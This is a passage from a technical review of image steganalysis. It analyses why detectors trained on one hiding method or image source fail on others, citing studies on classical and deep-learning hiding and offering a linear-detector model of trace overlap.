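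Training a detector on a method that is hard to detect does not necessarily make it good at detecting other methods. HILL and MiPOD are about equally hard to detect, yet a detector trained on HILL had an error of 27.6% on S-UNIWARD, while one trained on MiPOD had 15.8%. The larger gaps are unlikely to be due to chance in training. When Singh and colleagues retrained the WOW detector on five random divisions of the BOSSbase images, its error had a standard deviation of less than 0.4 percentage points, although errors on unseen methods may well vary more than that.

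### A doubtful asymmetry in JPEG files

*Steganalyzer performances in operational contexts* reports a much larger asymmetry between two JPEG methods, J-UNIWARD and nsF5. nsF5 refines F5, an early method that picks JPEG coefficients at random and reduces their absolute value by one.

The experiment used 2,000 photographs of 512 by 512 pixels, converted to JPEG, with a relative payload of 0.1. The detector combined a set of hand-crafted JPEG statistics called CC-PEV with an ensemble of simple classifiers. When trained on nsF5, it had an AUC of 0.74 on J-UNIWARD, but when trained on J-UNIWARD, it had an AUC of 0.54 on nsF5. Replacing J-UNIWARD with HUGO gave almost the same results, 0.75 and 0.54. The proposed explanation is that nsF5 disturbs an image more, so a classifier can learn more from it.

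Other results from the same experiments make both numbers hard to trust. When the detector trained on J-UNIWARD was tested on J-UNIWARD images with half the payload, its AUC was 0.50. It had apparently learned almost nothing about J-UNIWARD, so its poor result on nsF5 does not measure how well knowledge of one method transfers to another.

The AUC of 0.74 has a different problem, which is that it did not fall with the payload. The detector trained on nsF5 scored 0.74 on J-UNIWARD images at payloads of 0.1 and 0.05, and 0.75 at 0.005. Hiding a twentieth of the data should leave far weaker traces, so the steady AUC suggests that the classifier was responding to some other difference between the covers and the stego files, perhaps in how the software saved them. The experiment is therefore poor evidence for transfer in either direction.

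Butora and Fridrich cite earlier work on JPEG files in which a detector trained on several hiding methods failed on –F5, a variant of F5 that reverses the direction of the changes. The variant is otherwise easy to detect.

### Deep hiding

The most extensive recent test concerns deep hiding, in which a neural network hides the payload and a second network, trained jointly with it, recovers the payload. Sun and colleagues call their benchmark SADBench. Seven of its hiding methods conceal one image inside another:

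- DS, UDH and StegFormer have separate networks for hiding and recovery. DS, introduced by Shumeet Baluja in 2017, was the early model for the field.
- HiNet, DeepMIH and PRIS use an invertible network, which hides an image when run forwards and recovers it when run backwards.
- CRoSS uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and produces a new picture instead of lightly altering an existing one.

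Five more methods, HiDDeN, SteganoGAN, FNNS, CLPSTNet and RoSteALS, hide text. Earlier benchmarks mostly hid random bits, but this one hid 10,000 hateful memes and 520 harmful instructions, because Sun and colleagues also wanted to know whether harmful content would survive hiding and recovery. The covers were 7,200 images from ALASKA#2, a varied set made for steganalysis research, and the high-quality photographs in DIV2K.

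The eight detectors were XuNet, SRNet, five other neural networks and an ensemble classifier using Spatial Rich Model statistics. Sun and colleagues trained them separately on each hiding method. On methods that hide images, the two best networks, StegNet and SiaStegNet, had an average F1 above 0.98 with either set of covers, and they averaged about 0.97 on methods that hide text.

Detection is near-perfect for these two networks and a few others when they are tested on the method they were trained on, but not for all eight. SRNet and ZhuNet had an AUC of 0.50 on DeepMIH images, no better than guessing, even after training on DeepMIH. Their scores on other methods are therefore little help in measuring how much worse detectors do when the method changes.

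The results across methods therefore mean most where the matched score was high. Sun and colleagues single out the following cases:

| Detector | Trained on | F1 on that method | F1 on other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| StegNet | StegFormer | 0.98 | DeepMIH 0.06, DS 0.01, CRoSS 0.01 |
| SiaStegNet | HiDDeN | 0.98 | CLPSTNet 0.03, FNNS 0.00, RoSteALS 0.00, SteganoGAN 0.00 |
| XuNet | DS | 0.83 | CRoSS 0.08 |
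| XuNet | CRoSS | 1.00 | HiNet 0.88, PRIS 0.88, UDH 0.86, DeepMIH 0.74 |

These tests evidently used DIV2K covers throughout. XuNet's matched score on DS was 0.83 on DIV2K and 0.97 on ALASKA#2. A change of cover collection therefore cannot explain the failures in the table, although Sun and colleagues found in a separate test that such a change can also make a detector fail.

StegNet's failure on CRoSS is the most surprising because CRoSS alters pictures heavily. Its output differs from the cover by an average of 17.5 brightness levels out of 255, compared with 1.5 for StegFormer. Yet StegNet caught nearly every StegFormer image and classified nearly every CRoSS image as a cover. A detector can miss even a large disturbance if it was trained to detect a different kind.

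XuNet's results show how much the direction of transfer can matter. It detected most images from four gentler methods after training on CRoSS, but missed nearly all CRoSS images after training on DS. Sun and colleagues suggest that transfer succeeds when two methods leave similar artefacts, but similarity alone would make transfer equally successful in both directions. The table does not include XuNet's result on DS after training on CRoSS, so it is unclear whether transfer between these two methods is asymmetric.

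Detectors also transferred poorly between the two types of payload. Using ALASKA#2 covers, Sun and colleagues trained detectors on methods that hide images and tested them on methods that hide text, then did the reverse. Each detector's F1, averaged over all the pairings, was between 0.10 and 0.30. When trained on hidden text, ZhuNet averaged an F1 of 0.66 on CRoSS and the rich-model classifier averaged 0.60. Sun and colleagues take this as partial detection, but a detector that flags every image has an F1 of 0.67 on a balanced test set, so these two averages are not evidence of detection without the false-alarm rates.

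### Lost signal or misplaced threshold

The F1 scores near zero could mean that the detector can't distinguish the stego images from covers or, as in the *REALIS* comparison, that its threshold is misplaced. Suppose a detector scores covers at about 0.01 and stego images from its training method at about 0.99, with the threshold at 0.5. If images from an unfamiliar method score about 0.2, the detector misses them all and its F1 is 0. But they all score higher than the covers, so the AUC is 1, and lowering the threshold to 0.1 would catch them. If the unfamiliar images score about 0.01, just as the covers do, F1 is again 0, but the AUC is 0.5 and no threshold can separate them from the covers.

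Measuring AUC across methods would separate the two cases. Sun and colleagues report AUC only for detectors tested on the method they were trained on, so their results don't show how much of the collapse a better threshold could fix. The classical experiments are more informative. Singh and colleagues used the best possible threshold and still found large losses, and Butora and Fridrich compared detectors at nearly equal false-alarm rates. Some of the signal does disappear for those methods, though usually not all of it.

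In the older results, the five-method network's 67.4% miss rate on HUGO and 5.9% false-alarm rate correspond to an F1 score of 0.47, assuming equal numbers of cover and stego images. Even its counterpart that missed 72% of ±1 images had an F1 of 0.42. The scores of 0.00 to 0.08 for deep hiding are far worse than any in the classical study, so the choice of measure does not explain the difference. The training sets may explain part of it, since Butora and Fridrich trained on at least three methods at a time and Sun and colleagues trained on one.

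A second set of experiments on deep hiding had more mixed results. In *Zero-Shot Interpretable Image Steganalysis for Invertible Image Hiding*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained six detectors on the output of an invertible hiding network based on HiNet, with 30,000 pictures of faces as covers. They then tested the detectors on other hiding methods with general photographs as covers, so both the method and the covers differed from those used in training.

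StegNet was again among the best. On 5,000 images from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, it was 89% accurate on an early video-hiding method by Weng and colleagues, 80% on StegMamba, 75% on DeepMIH and 62% on HiNet. On LiDiNet and StegFormer it was 50% accurate, which is no better than guessing. All six detectors did better than chance on the method by Weng and colleagues, with 67% to 91% accuracy, and five of them did best on it. A detector trained on one deep hiding method can therefore sometimes detect another. The low figure for HiNet is odd because the training images came from a closely related network. The change from faces to everyday scenes may partly explain it.

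Accuracy also depends on the threshold, so a detector with 50% accuracy can still produce a usable signal, just as one with a low F1 can. Some results were well below 50%. On photographs from ImageNet, another large collection, YeNet had an accuracy of 40% against a version of StegFormer that hides several images at once. If the test set was balanced, YeNet flagged covers more often than stego images, by about 20 percentage points. With thousands of test images, a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The hidden data made YeNet less likely to flag an image, so lowering the threshold might not have helped.

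In *Your Secrets Are Showing*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence that many deep hiding methods leave a common trace. They trained HiNet in the usual way, then applied the part that recovers hidden images to stego images from ten other hiding networks it had not been trained on. The outputs were crude mixtures of the cover and hidden images, but people could often recognise what the hidden image showed.

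To measure this, Liu and colleagues gave each recovered picture to a vision model, which searched for the original among thousands of candidates. Guessing would put the right image first less than 0.1% of the time. With images from COCO, the vision model ranked the original first for 65% of the pictures hidden by a network called Ectformer, 35% for URSMamba and 23% for UDH. The figure was only 0.7% for StegFormer and 0.6% for Baluja's method, which Sun and colleagues call DS.

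So a network trained on one hiding method can pick up traces of several other methods, including ones that use networks with quite different designs. This makes it more likely that some of the failures in the benchmark come from the features the classifiers learned to use, and that a better detector could recover part of the loss. The evidence is not conclusive, because Liu and colleagues applied their recovery network to images they already knew were stego images, which gives no false-alarm rate for ordinary covers.

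Detection transfers poorly to or from StegFormer in all three sets of experiments. HiNet's recovery network extracted little from StegFormer's images, the detectors that Wang and colleagues trained were close to guessing on its single-image version, and StegNet failed on three other methods after training on StegFormer. Yet StegNet detected StegFormer almost perfectly when trained on examples of it. StegFormer's traces are therefore easy to find, but they seem to have little in common with those of the other networks. There is some overlap, since the share of StegFormer images identified rose from 0.7% to 14% when Liu and colleagues changed HiNet's training to make it rely more on fine detail in the covers.

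### Why the two kinds of test are hard to compare

Deep hiding carries far more data than the classical methods. A colour image hidden inside another of the same size is a payload of 24 bits per pixel, the largest in the benchmark. Each colour pixel consists of three numbers, so this is 8 bits per number, twenty times the 0.4 bits that Butora and Fridrich hid in each greyscale value. The true amount of information is somewhat lower because the recipient gets back only an approximate copy, but the gap is still very large.

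The image-hiding methods also change the cover more. The adaptive methods in the classical experiments alter about 9% of the pixels by one brightness level, an average change of 0.09 levels. DeepMIH, which changes the cover least of the image-hiding methods in the benchmark, alters values by an average of about 1.1 levels on DIV2K, roughly twelve times as much.

Such changes are easy to detect when the detector can train on examples of the method. In *On the Possible Detectability of Image-in-Image Steganography*, Mallet and Bas (2026) trained a separate support vector machine for each of five methods, using Spatial Rich Model statistics, a technique that predates deep hiding. The detectors classified more than 99% of images correctly for HiNet, PRIS, DeepMIH and the method of Weng and colleagues, and 80% for Baluja's.

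These results also cast doubt on part of the benchmark. Mallet and Bas reached 99.9% accuracy on DeepMIH, but the rich-model classifier that Sun and colleagues trained reached only 51% to 52% on the same method. Mallet and Bas used the published version of DeepMIH, while Sun and colleagues trained the hiding network themselves. Mallet and Bas also used images from COCO and a different type of classifier. Any of these differences might explain the gap, so a detector's poor result in the benchmark does not prove that its basic approach cannot work. This doubt does not apply to StegNet and SiaStegNet, which did very well on the methods they were trained on but still failed on others.

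At 0.4 bpp, classical methods leave faint traces, and even a dedicated detector misses many of the stego images. With deep hiding, a detector can score almost perfectly on one method and fail almost completely on another that disturbs the cover much more. The benchmark's F1 of 0.01 therefore shouldn't be used to predict how much a detector would lose on HILL or MiPOD, nor should the milder losses between those methods be used to predict losses on hiding networks.

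### Do attacks transfer better than detectors?

Sun and colleagues conclude that hiding methods carry over well to new conditions, while detectors do not. The first claim is well supported for hidden images. When they trained DeepMIH on DIV2K covers and used it on ALASKA#2, the recovered images were as close to the originals as they had been on DIV2K.

Hidden text was more fragile than hidden pictures. A few wrong bits can spoil a sentence but hardly matter in a picture. CLPSTNet recovered 98% of its messages exactly when they came from the same collection of instructions as its training messages, but only 38% when they came from a different one. For FNNS, the share fell from 93% to 49%.

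The comparison with detectors is uneven, however. The tests of hiding methods measured how closely the stego image resembled the cover and how well the recipient could recover the payload, but not whether the stego images escaped detection under the new conditions. A method can allow good recovery and still be easy to detect. DeepMIH recovers hidden images almost perfectly, but StegNet detects it with an F1 of 0.995 after training on it.

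The sender and recipient also keep using the same pair of networks when the covers or messages change. A detector facing an unseen method has a harder task because the embedding itself is new to it. The closest equivalent for the recipient would be recovering a payload with a network trained for another hiding method. No sender would plan on that, but Liu and colleagues in effect tried it, with success rates ranging from less than 1% to 65%.

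## Why does training on one method not carry over to another?

Training adjusts a detector to separate files with hidden data from files without it, using any difference between them in the training set. This process doesn't favour a general sign of hidden data, and such a sign may not exist. Each hiding method alters files in its own way, so the detector learns the traces of the methods it was trained on. How well it detects another method depends on how much that method's trace overlaps with the learned ones, an overlap that can be defined exactly for a simple detector.

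### A linear detector and two hiding methods

Suppose an analyst describes each image by a list of features, such as the counts in a rich model, and subtracts the average so that covers have a mean of 0. The covariance matrix Σ records how much each feature varies across covers and which features vary together. Hiding method A shifts the average by a vector a, and method B shifts it by b. Assume for now that neither method changes Σ and that all scores follow bell curves.

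A linear detector multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and flags the image if the total exceeds a threshold. With weights w, method A raises the average score by wᵀa, while the scores of covers have a standard deviation of √(wᵀΣw). The best weights make the ratio of these two numbers as large as possible, and they are

w = Σ⁻¹a.

These weights favour features that A moves a lot compared with their natural variation. The ratio is then

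d_A = √(aᵀΣ⁻¹a),

which is the distance between the average cover and the average A image, in standard deviations. It measures how detectable A is.

If the same detector receives images made with B, their average score lies above that of covers by

aᵀΣ⁻¹b / d_A = d_B cos θ

standard deviations. Here d_B is the distance that a detector trained on B would achieve, and θ is the angle between the two shifts after rescaling the features so that covers vary equally in all directions.

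Suppose a detector uses two independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1. Method A raises feature 1 by 3, while method B raises feature 1 by 1.5 and feature 2 by 2.6. The two methods are equally detectable, because √(1.5² + 2.6²) ≈ 3. But a detector trained on A gives feature 2 a weight of zero, because A does not change it. That detector therefore picks up only B's increase of 1.5 in feature 1, and cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two methods' shifts, is 0.5.

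A false-alarm rate of 5% puts the threshold 1.645 standard deviations above the average cover. The detector then catches a share Φ(d_B cos θ − 1.645) of the B images, where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z. With d = 3 for both methods, the results are:

| cos θ | Signal on B | B images caught | AUC on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (same trace) | 3.0 | 91% | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 44% | 0.86 |
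| 0 | 0 | 5% | 0.50 |
| −0.3 | −0.9 | 0.5% | 0.26 |

A detector trained on B would catch 91% of B images in every row. At cos θ = 0, the detector trained on A flags B images exactly as often as covers, and at −0.3 it flags them less often. Moving the threshold does not make up the difference, since at cos θ = 0.5 the analyst could catch 91% of B images only by accepting false alarms on 44% of covers.

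Negative values arise easily when features vary together, even though both methods disturb the image. Suppose two features have a correlation of 0.8 in covers, perhaps because both rise with the amount of texture. Method A raises only feature 1, by 1.8. The best detector for A subtracts 0.8 times feature 2 from feature 1, which cancels much of the natural variation and gives d = 3. If method B raises only feature 2, also by 1.8, then B is just as detectable as A, but its images score 2.4 standard deviations below the average cover on A's detector, which would catch about 3 in 100,000 of them. Image detectors routinely subtract predicted content, so the model gives a reason to expect some unfamiliar stego images to look cleaner than covers.

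When a detector uses many features, two unrelated hiding methods are unlikely to shift them in similar directions. The cosine between two random directions among n independent features has a magnitude of roughly 1/√n, or about 0.005 for the 34,671 features of the Spatial Rich Model. The realistic figure is higher because many of those features nearly duplicate one another. Still, when a detector transfers well, the two methods probably have something in common.

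Training on more images of method A does not solve the problem. Lubenko's 2013 thesis, *Towards Robust Steganalysis*, suggests that the loss in performance from a change of covers may combine estimation error, which comes from learning from too few examples, and adaptation error, which comes from the difference between the training and test data. The same division fits a change of method. Unlimited examples of A would bring the weights to exactly Σ⁻¹a and remove the estimation error, but the signal on B would still be only d_B cos θ.

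### The case of −F5

The JPEG method −F5, which defeated the detector that Butora and Fridrich mention, shows how a negative cosine can arise. It raises a coefficient's absolute value by one, whereas F5 lowers it by one. The original study is evidently *Novelty Detection in Blind Steganalysis* by Pevný and Fridrich, which Binghamton University's *Publications* list under a September 2008 workshop in Oxford.

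JPEG files contain many small coefficients and few large ones. Suppose that 2,000 coefficients have an absolute value of 1, 1,000 have 2 and 600 have 3, and that the sender changes a tenth of each group. F5 lowers the absolute values it changes by 1, so the middle group loses 100 coefficients to the group below and gains 60 from the group above, which leaves 960. −F5 raises them by 1, so the middle group loses 100 to the group above and gains 200 from the group below, which makes 1,100. The two methods have opposite effects at any value that has more coefficients just below it and fewer just above. A detector trained on F5 learns to treat a shortage as a sign of hidden data, but −F5 produces a surplus. In the linear model, cos θ is then strongly negative for these features, so −F5 files look even less like F5 files than covers do.

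Training on several methods didn't help, and the detector's voting rule may explain why. Pevný and Fridrich built one classifier for each pair of classes and assigned each image to the class with the most votes. With K hiding methods, K of these classifiers compare cover images with a hiding method. If all K put −F5 files on the cover side, "cover" receives K votes and each hiding method can receive at most K − 1. This explanation is inferred from the voting rule, and the classifiers had curved boundaries, which the linear model does not describe. Butora and Fridrich give no miss rate for −F5.

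An analyst could not simply add examples of −F5 to the training set of a single linear detector. If the shifts caused by F5 and −F5 were exactly opposite and equally common in training, they would average to zero and leave the detector nothing to learn. A multi-class detector avoids this cancellation because it learns a separate boundary for each method.

### Do real methods fit the model?

The shift hypothesis is the assumption that embedding shifts the average without changing Σ. Butora and Fridrich checked it on covers and the seven methods of their main experiment. They trained a linear classifier on rich-model features for each of the 28 pairs among these eight classes, which gave each image 28 scores. They then measured the averages and covariances of these scores on 3,000 further images per class.

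The hypothesis held approximately for the modern content-adaptive methods but failed for plain ±1 embedding, whose covariance matrix had a completely different structure. For edge-adaptive embedding, the structure was similar but the entries were about ten times as large as those of covers. Butora and Fridrich attribute this to the number of changes, because edge-adaptive embedding alters about 16% of pixels and the modern adaptive methods about 9%. But ±1 embedding alters only about 6% and has the most unusual covariance of all, so the location of the changes evidently matters too.

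If the scores of B images have a standard deviation s times that of cover scores, the detector catches a share Φ((d_B cos θ − 1.645) / s) of B images. If the covariances are ten times as large, s is about 3.2. A detector whose training trace has nothing in common with B's would then catch 30% of B images instead of 5%, purely because their scores vary more. But a detector trained on a method with the same average shift as B would catch 67% instead of 91%.

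These measurements cover only directions that help to separate the seven known methods, and they do not include the angles between the shifts. Error rates allow a rough estimate of the angles. In the model, the lowest average error that any threshold can give is Φ(−signal / 2). When Singh and colleagues trained their network on WOW and tested it on HILL, the error of 33.0% corresponds to a signal of 0.88. The network trained on HILL itself had an error of 13.9%, which corresponds to a signal of 2.17. Dividing the two gives cos θ = 0.41. The same calculation for all their pairs gives:

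| Pair of methods | cos θ, training on the first and testing on the second | cos θ, training on the second and testing on the first |
|---|---|---|
| WOW, S-UNIWARD | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| WOW, HILL | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| WOW, MiPOD | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| S-UNIWARD, HILL | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| S-UNIWARD, MiPOD | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| HILL, MiPOD | 0.74 | 0.84 |

Two vectors have only one angle between them, so the columns should agree. They do for S-UNIWARD and MiPOD, roughly for two other pairs, and not at all for WOW and HILL. The model therefore captures the fact that these four methods share a good part of their traces, but misses something about direction. One likely reason is that the model gives every detector the same list of features, whereas the networks trained on WOW and HILL each learn their own, and these differ.

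The conversion also helps explain the results for HUGO and edge-adaptive embedding, two methods that Butora and Fridrich's networks, trained on five others, had not seen. The networks missed far more HUGO images. In the model, this is mostly because HUGO is harder to detect, with d at about 2.4, compared with 3.6 for edge-adaptive embedding. The overlap with what the networks had learned differed less, at about 0.45 for HUGO and 0.55 for edge-adaptive embedding. Roughly half of each signal carried over, and because HUGO's was weaker to begin with, what remained was often too weak to raise an alarm. These figures are approximate, because the outputs of such networks do not follow bell curves.

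The multi-class network's labels for the unseen images also indicate partial overlap between methods. For each new method, the labels were spread over several known methods. The network classified 23% of the edge-adaptive images as MiPOD, 20% as S-UNIWARD and 13% as ±1 embedding. It classified 11% of the HUGO images as MiPOD, 10% as S-UNIWARD and 8% as HILL, several times the rates at which it gave those labels to covers.

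A similar comparison may partly explain the erratic results for ±1 embedding. The multi-class network and the two-way network, which only separates "cover" from "stego", both did worst on it when the training set lacked S-UNIWARD. Both results correspond to a signal of about 0.9, roughly half of what the same designs achieved after training on all four adaptive methods. Random variation in training is unlikely to have produced the same weakness in both networks. A later network trained on all seven methods mislabelled 0.9% of ±1 images as S-UNIWARD and at most 0.2% as any other hiding method. These rates are small, but they also suggest that S-UNIWARD leaves the trace most similar to that of ±1 embedding.

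### The nsF5 asymmetry contradicts the model

Under the equal-covariance model, a detector trained on A receives a signal of d_B cos θ from B, and a detector trained on B receives d_A cos θ from A. Since cos θ is the same in both directions, transfer should work better from the harder-to-detect method to the easier one, provided the traces overlap at all.

In *Steganalyzer performances in operational contexts*, training on nsF5 transferred better to J-UNIWARD than the reverse, even though nsF5 was clearly easier to detect. A detector trained on nsF5 reached an AUC of 0.79 on nsF5 images with half the payload, while the equivalent test on J-UNIWARD gave 0.50. If differences in detectability explained the asymmetry, training on J-UNIWARD should have transferred better. To fit the reported AUCs, J-UNIWARD would have to be about six times as detectable as nsF5.

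The paper's explanation, that nsF5 gives the classifier more to learn from, is an argument about estimation error. It sounds reasonable, but in the linear model it cannot reverse the prediction. With a limited training set, the learned weights contain noise. If ν stands for the amount of noise, the average signals become approximately

d_A d_B cos θ / √(d_A² + ν) for training on A and testing on B,

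d_A d_B cos θ / √(d_B² + ν) for training on B and testing on A.

If A is the easier method, d_A is larger and the signal in the upper line is always the smaller of the two. Heavy noise makes the two signals nearly equal but never reverses their order.

Unequal covariances could swap the two methods' AUCs, since a wide scatter in the nsF5 scores would lower the AUC on nsF5, but there are no measurements of those covariances to test this. The suspected fault in the data is at least as likely an explanation. At a twentieth of the payload, the model predicts an AUC of about 0.51 on J-UNIWARD, while the reported value is 0.75, and no angle between the two methods can account for the difference.

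### What neural networks add

With hand-made features, the analyst decides in advance what to measure, and training only sets the weights. A network also learns what to measure, so training on one method can narrow its features as well as its weights. In a related experiment, Butora and Fridrich trained four SRNets, one each on HILL, WOW, S-UNIWARD and MiPOD, and removed the last layer of each. They joined the outputs into 2,048 numbers per image and trained a small network to classify images from these.

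This combined detector missed 85% of ±1 images at a false-alarm rate of 3.4%, which corresponds to a signal of about 0.8. A single network trained on all four methods together had a signal of about 1.8 on the same kind of image. On the four methods both had learned, the combined detector's signal was only 15% to 27% lower than the single network's. So features learned from one method at a time carried over to the unseen method much less well than features learned from several at once. The experiment used one network design and one unseen method, so the size of the effect may differ for other designs or methods.

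Networks may also learn shortcuts, which are cues that separate the two classes in the training set but are not what the experimenter meant to capture. This is a particular risk in steganalysis because each cover is paired with its own stego version. The pairing helps a network find what separates the classes, but that includes any incidental difference between the two files. If the software saves stego files with slightly different rounding, for instance, that difference is present in every pair, and a network can learn it instead of the embedding. A shortcut may well explain the AUC that did not fall with the payload, and that result came from a much simpler classifier.

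An easy training task could make a network rely more on shortcuts. Networks usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, which is −ln p for an image when the network assigns probability p to the correct answer. The training signal that changes the network's score is proportional to 1 − p, which is 0.5 when the network is guessing and 0.01 once it is 99% sure of the correct answer. Once one cue has made the network nearly certain, little training signal therefore remains for learning others. The linear detector with weights Σ⁻¹a avoids this problem because it uses every feature that helps.

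This would explain why some detectors of deep hiding are almost perfect on one method and useless on another, but the evidence is mixed. In the benchmark by Sun and colleagues, StegNet, trained on StegFormer, detected that method almost perfectly but failed on three others. But XuNet, trained on CRoSS, detected that method perfectly and still caught most images from four others, which this explanation does not predict.

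Another possible shortcut is the fingerprint of the hiding network itself. Many image-producing networks shrink their feature maps and then enlarge them. A common way to enlarge a map is to place its values two positions apart and spread each one over three positions. The output positions along a row then alternate between receiving contributions from one value and from two. Unless training compensates exactly, this leaves a faint pattern that repeats every two pixels. The pattern depends on the network's design and trained weights and has little to do with the payload. A detector that had learned it would in effect recognise the network that made the image.

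Detectors of deep hiding may rely on such fingerprints, but this is conjecture. A direct test would be to run the hiding network with a blank payload. If the detector still flagged the image, it would be responding to the network rather than the message. Fingerprints cannot be the only trace, because Liu and colleagues recovered recognisable hidden pictures with a network trained for a different hiding method. The payload itself therefore leaves marks that several methods share.

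The remaining cause is the threshold. A detector that minimises its average error on method A puts the threshold halfway between the average scores of covers and A images. Suppose A is as easy to detect as many deep hiding methods, with d = 8. The threshold is then 4 standard deviations above the average cover, so there are almost no false alarms. Suppose also that method B is just as easy to detect by a detector trained on it, and that cos θ = 0.25. The detector trained on A then scores B images only 2 standard deviations above covers on average, and catches 2% of them, for an F1 of 0.04. The AUC is still 0.92, and lowering the threshold to allow 5% false alarms would let the detector catch 64% of B images.

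Butora and Fridrich's results show a threshold effect. After training on the four adaptive methods, their two-way network missed fewer ±1 images than their multi-class network (26% versus 43%) but raised more false alarms on covers (13.9% versus 5.8%). The two networks separated ±1 images from covers almost equally well, by 1.7 and 1.8 standard deviations respectively.

Seemingly minor training choices also affect the detector's threshold. Butora and Fridrich made covers half of every training batch, however many hiding methods they included. If they had used seven methods and drawn all classes equally often, covers would have made up only an eighth of the batch, and the network would have raised more false alarms. It would probably also have caught more images from unfamiliar methods, without having learned anything more about them. An analyst can correct the threshold afterwards without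 examples of the new method, because the false-alarm rate depends only on covers, though these need to resemble the covers under inspection.

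## How much of the failure comes from the images instead of the method?

A detector can also fail on a hiding method from its own training set if the cover images come from a source it wasn't trained on. In *Cover-source mismatch in steganalysis*, Mallet, Beneš and Cogranne (2024) review 102 papers on this problem. They cite one study in which a change of camera raised a detector's error rate from 15% to the level of guessing.

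### How a photograph gets its noise

Every step between the scene and the finished file changes the noise that image detectors examine. A high ISO setting, used in dim light, amplifies the sensor's noise along with its signal. Each pixel on the sensor records only one colour, so software estimates the other two from the pixels around it. The dependence between neighbouring pixels that SPAM measures begins with this step, called demosaicking.

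Editing changes the noise further. Denoising averages neighbouring pixels, so their noise tends to rise and fall together. Sharpening exaggerates the differences between neighbours, which tends to push their noise in opposite directions. Abecidan and colleagues show both effects in two versions of the same raw photograph. Shrinking an image also smooths it, whereas cropping leaves the remaining pixels unchanged. JPEG compression converts 8-by-8 pixel blocks into frequency coefficients and rounds each one to a multiple of a number in the file's quantization table. Coarse rounding removes much of the fine noise.

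Mallet and colleagues pooled results from five studies and found that JPEG compression had the largest effect on detectors, and that later steps generally mattered more than earlier ones. The ranking is rough because they divided each increase in error by the error without a mismatch, so a rise from 1% to 11% counts as ten times as severe as a rise from 10% to 20%.

These differences matter because embedding often shifts an image's statistics much less than a change of cover source does. In the linear model from the previous section, a new source can therefore harm detection in two ways.

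First, a new image source can shift the scores of all images. Suppose a detector separates covers from stego images by 3 standard deviations, with its threshold halfway between them. If all images from the new source score 4 standard deviations higher, the detector flags 99% of covers. If they all score 4 lower, it catches fewer than 1% of stego images. In both cases, covers and stego images are still 3 standard deviations apart, so a new threshold would fix the detector.

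The second kind of damage comes from changed correlations, and no threshold can repair it. Take the earlier example of two features that have a correlation of 0.8 in covers. The hiding method raises feature 1 by 1.8, and the detector subtracts 0.8 times feature 2 to cancel natural variation. The standard deviation that remains is

√(1 + 0.8² − 2 × 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.6,

which gives a signal of 1.8 / 0.6 = 3. Now suppose that the correlation in the new source is −0.8. The same subtraction then adds to the variation, and the standard deviation becomes

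√(1 + 0.8² + 2 × 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 1.71.

The signal falls to 1.05, and the lowest average error that any threshold can give rises from 7% to 30%, although the hiding method makes the same change as before. A detector trained on the new source would add feature 2 instead of subtracting it, which would bring the signal back to 3. Mallet and colleagues show that such reversals occur. In their example, three programs converted the same kind of raw images, and the correlation between two JPEG coefficients came out almost opposite.

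### Difficult sources and mismatched sources

Some images are hard for any detector, so a high error rate on new images does not prove a mismatch. In *Steganalysis into the Wild* (2018), Giboulot, Cogranne and Bas introduced the intrinsic difficulty of a source, which is the error rate of a detector trained and tested on that source. The regret is the extra error of a detector trained on another source.

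In *The Cover Source Mismatch Problem in Deep-Learning Steganalysis* (2022), Giboulot, Bas and colleagues measured both for EfficientNet, one of the networks from the Backpack experiments. They used a single hiding method, J-UNIWARD, at 0.3 bits per JPEG coefficient. Each source supplied 10,000 small greyscale covers and their stego versions, and they trained on 70% of these. In one experiment, they used iPad Pro photographs shot at a single ISO setting and processed the same scenes in different ways. The table gives the average of the false-alarm and miss rates at the best threshold for each test set.

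| Trained on | Tested on default processing | Tested on mild sharpening | Tested on mild denoising | Tested on strong denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default processing | 10.2% | 23.0% | 11.8% | 28.6% |
| Mild sharpening | 16.9% | 19.5% | 21.9% | 33.6% |
| Mild denoising | 25.7% | 34.2% | 3.0% | 18.0% |
| Strong denoising | 44.0% | 45.9% | 13.0% | 0.6% |
| Mixture of sources | 13.6% | 21.0% | 4.9% | 1.2% |

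The detector trained on default processing has an error of 23.0% on mildly sharpened images and 28.6% on strongly denoised ones. The sharpened images are difficult even for a detector trained on them, which has an error of 19.5%, so the regret is only 3.5 percentage points. Strongly denoised images are very easy for a detector trained on them, so nearly all of the 28.6% comes from the mismatch.

A change in how images are processed can reduce a detector to guessing. With a Canon EOS 500D at ISO 1600, a network trained on strongly denoised images had an error of 0.1% on images of that kind. Its error was 50.0% on photographs from the same camera that were developed with a different program, while a network trained on those photographs had an error of 1.5%. These figures already use the best threshold, so the first network's output no longer separated images with hidden messages from images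 without them.

When the processing stayed the same, changing the camera and ISO setting usually added more than 5 percentage points to the detector's error. The Nikon D610, the best camera in the test, takes almost noiseless pictures at low ISO. A detector trained on these pictures had an error of only 1.6% on the same source, but 22.1% on pictures from a Lumix compact camera. A detector trained on the Lumix pictures had an error of 2.7% on the Nikon ones. Pictures in which hidden data is easy to detect can therefore be a poor choice for training.

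Giboulot and colleagues isolated the effect of the ISO setting by photographing the same scenes with one Leica camera. The regret was at most about 10 points, and in one case a detector trained at ISO 1250 did slightly better on ISO 1000 pictures than one trained at ISO 1000. They also separated smooth pictures from textured ones. Changing only the content added 1 to 13 points, while changing only the processing added 1 to 32.

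In the tests by Singh and colleagues, which also used the best threshold, switching between four classical hiding methods added at most 19 points. The images, payloads and networks differed, so the two sets of figures do not give an exact ratio. But changing how a photograph is edited can clearly harm detection at least as much as changing the hiding method.

The software that reads the files can also affect detection. In *The Effect of the JPEG Implementation on the Cover-Source Mismatch Error*, Beneš, Hofer and Böhme compared versions 6b and 7 of libjpeg, the standard free library for JPEG files. They embedded data in 10,000 colour images with J-UNIWARD and trained an ensemble of simple classifiers on rich-model statistics. To compute some of these statistics, the analyst decompresses each file, crops it slightly and compresses it again, so the result depends on the analyst's copy of the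 library as well as the sender's. The researchers tried all 16 combinations of versions for the sender and the analyst, in training and in testing.

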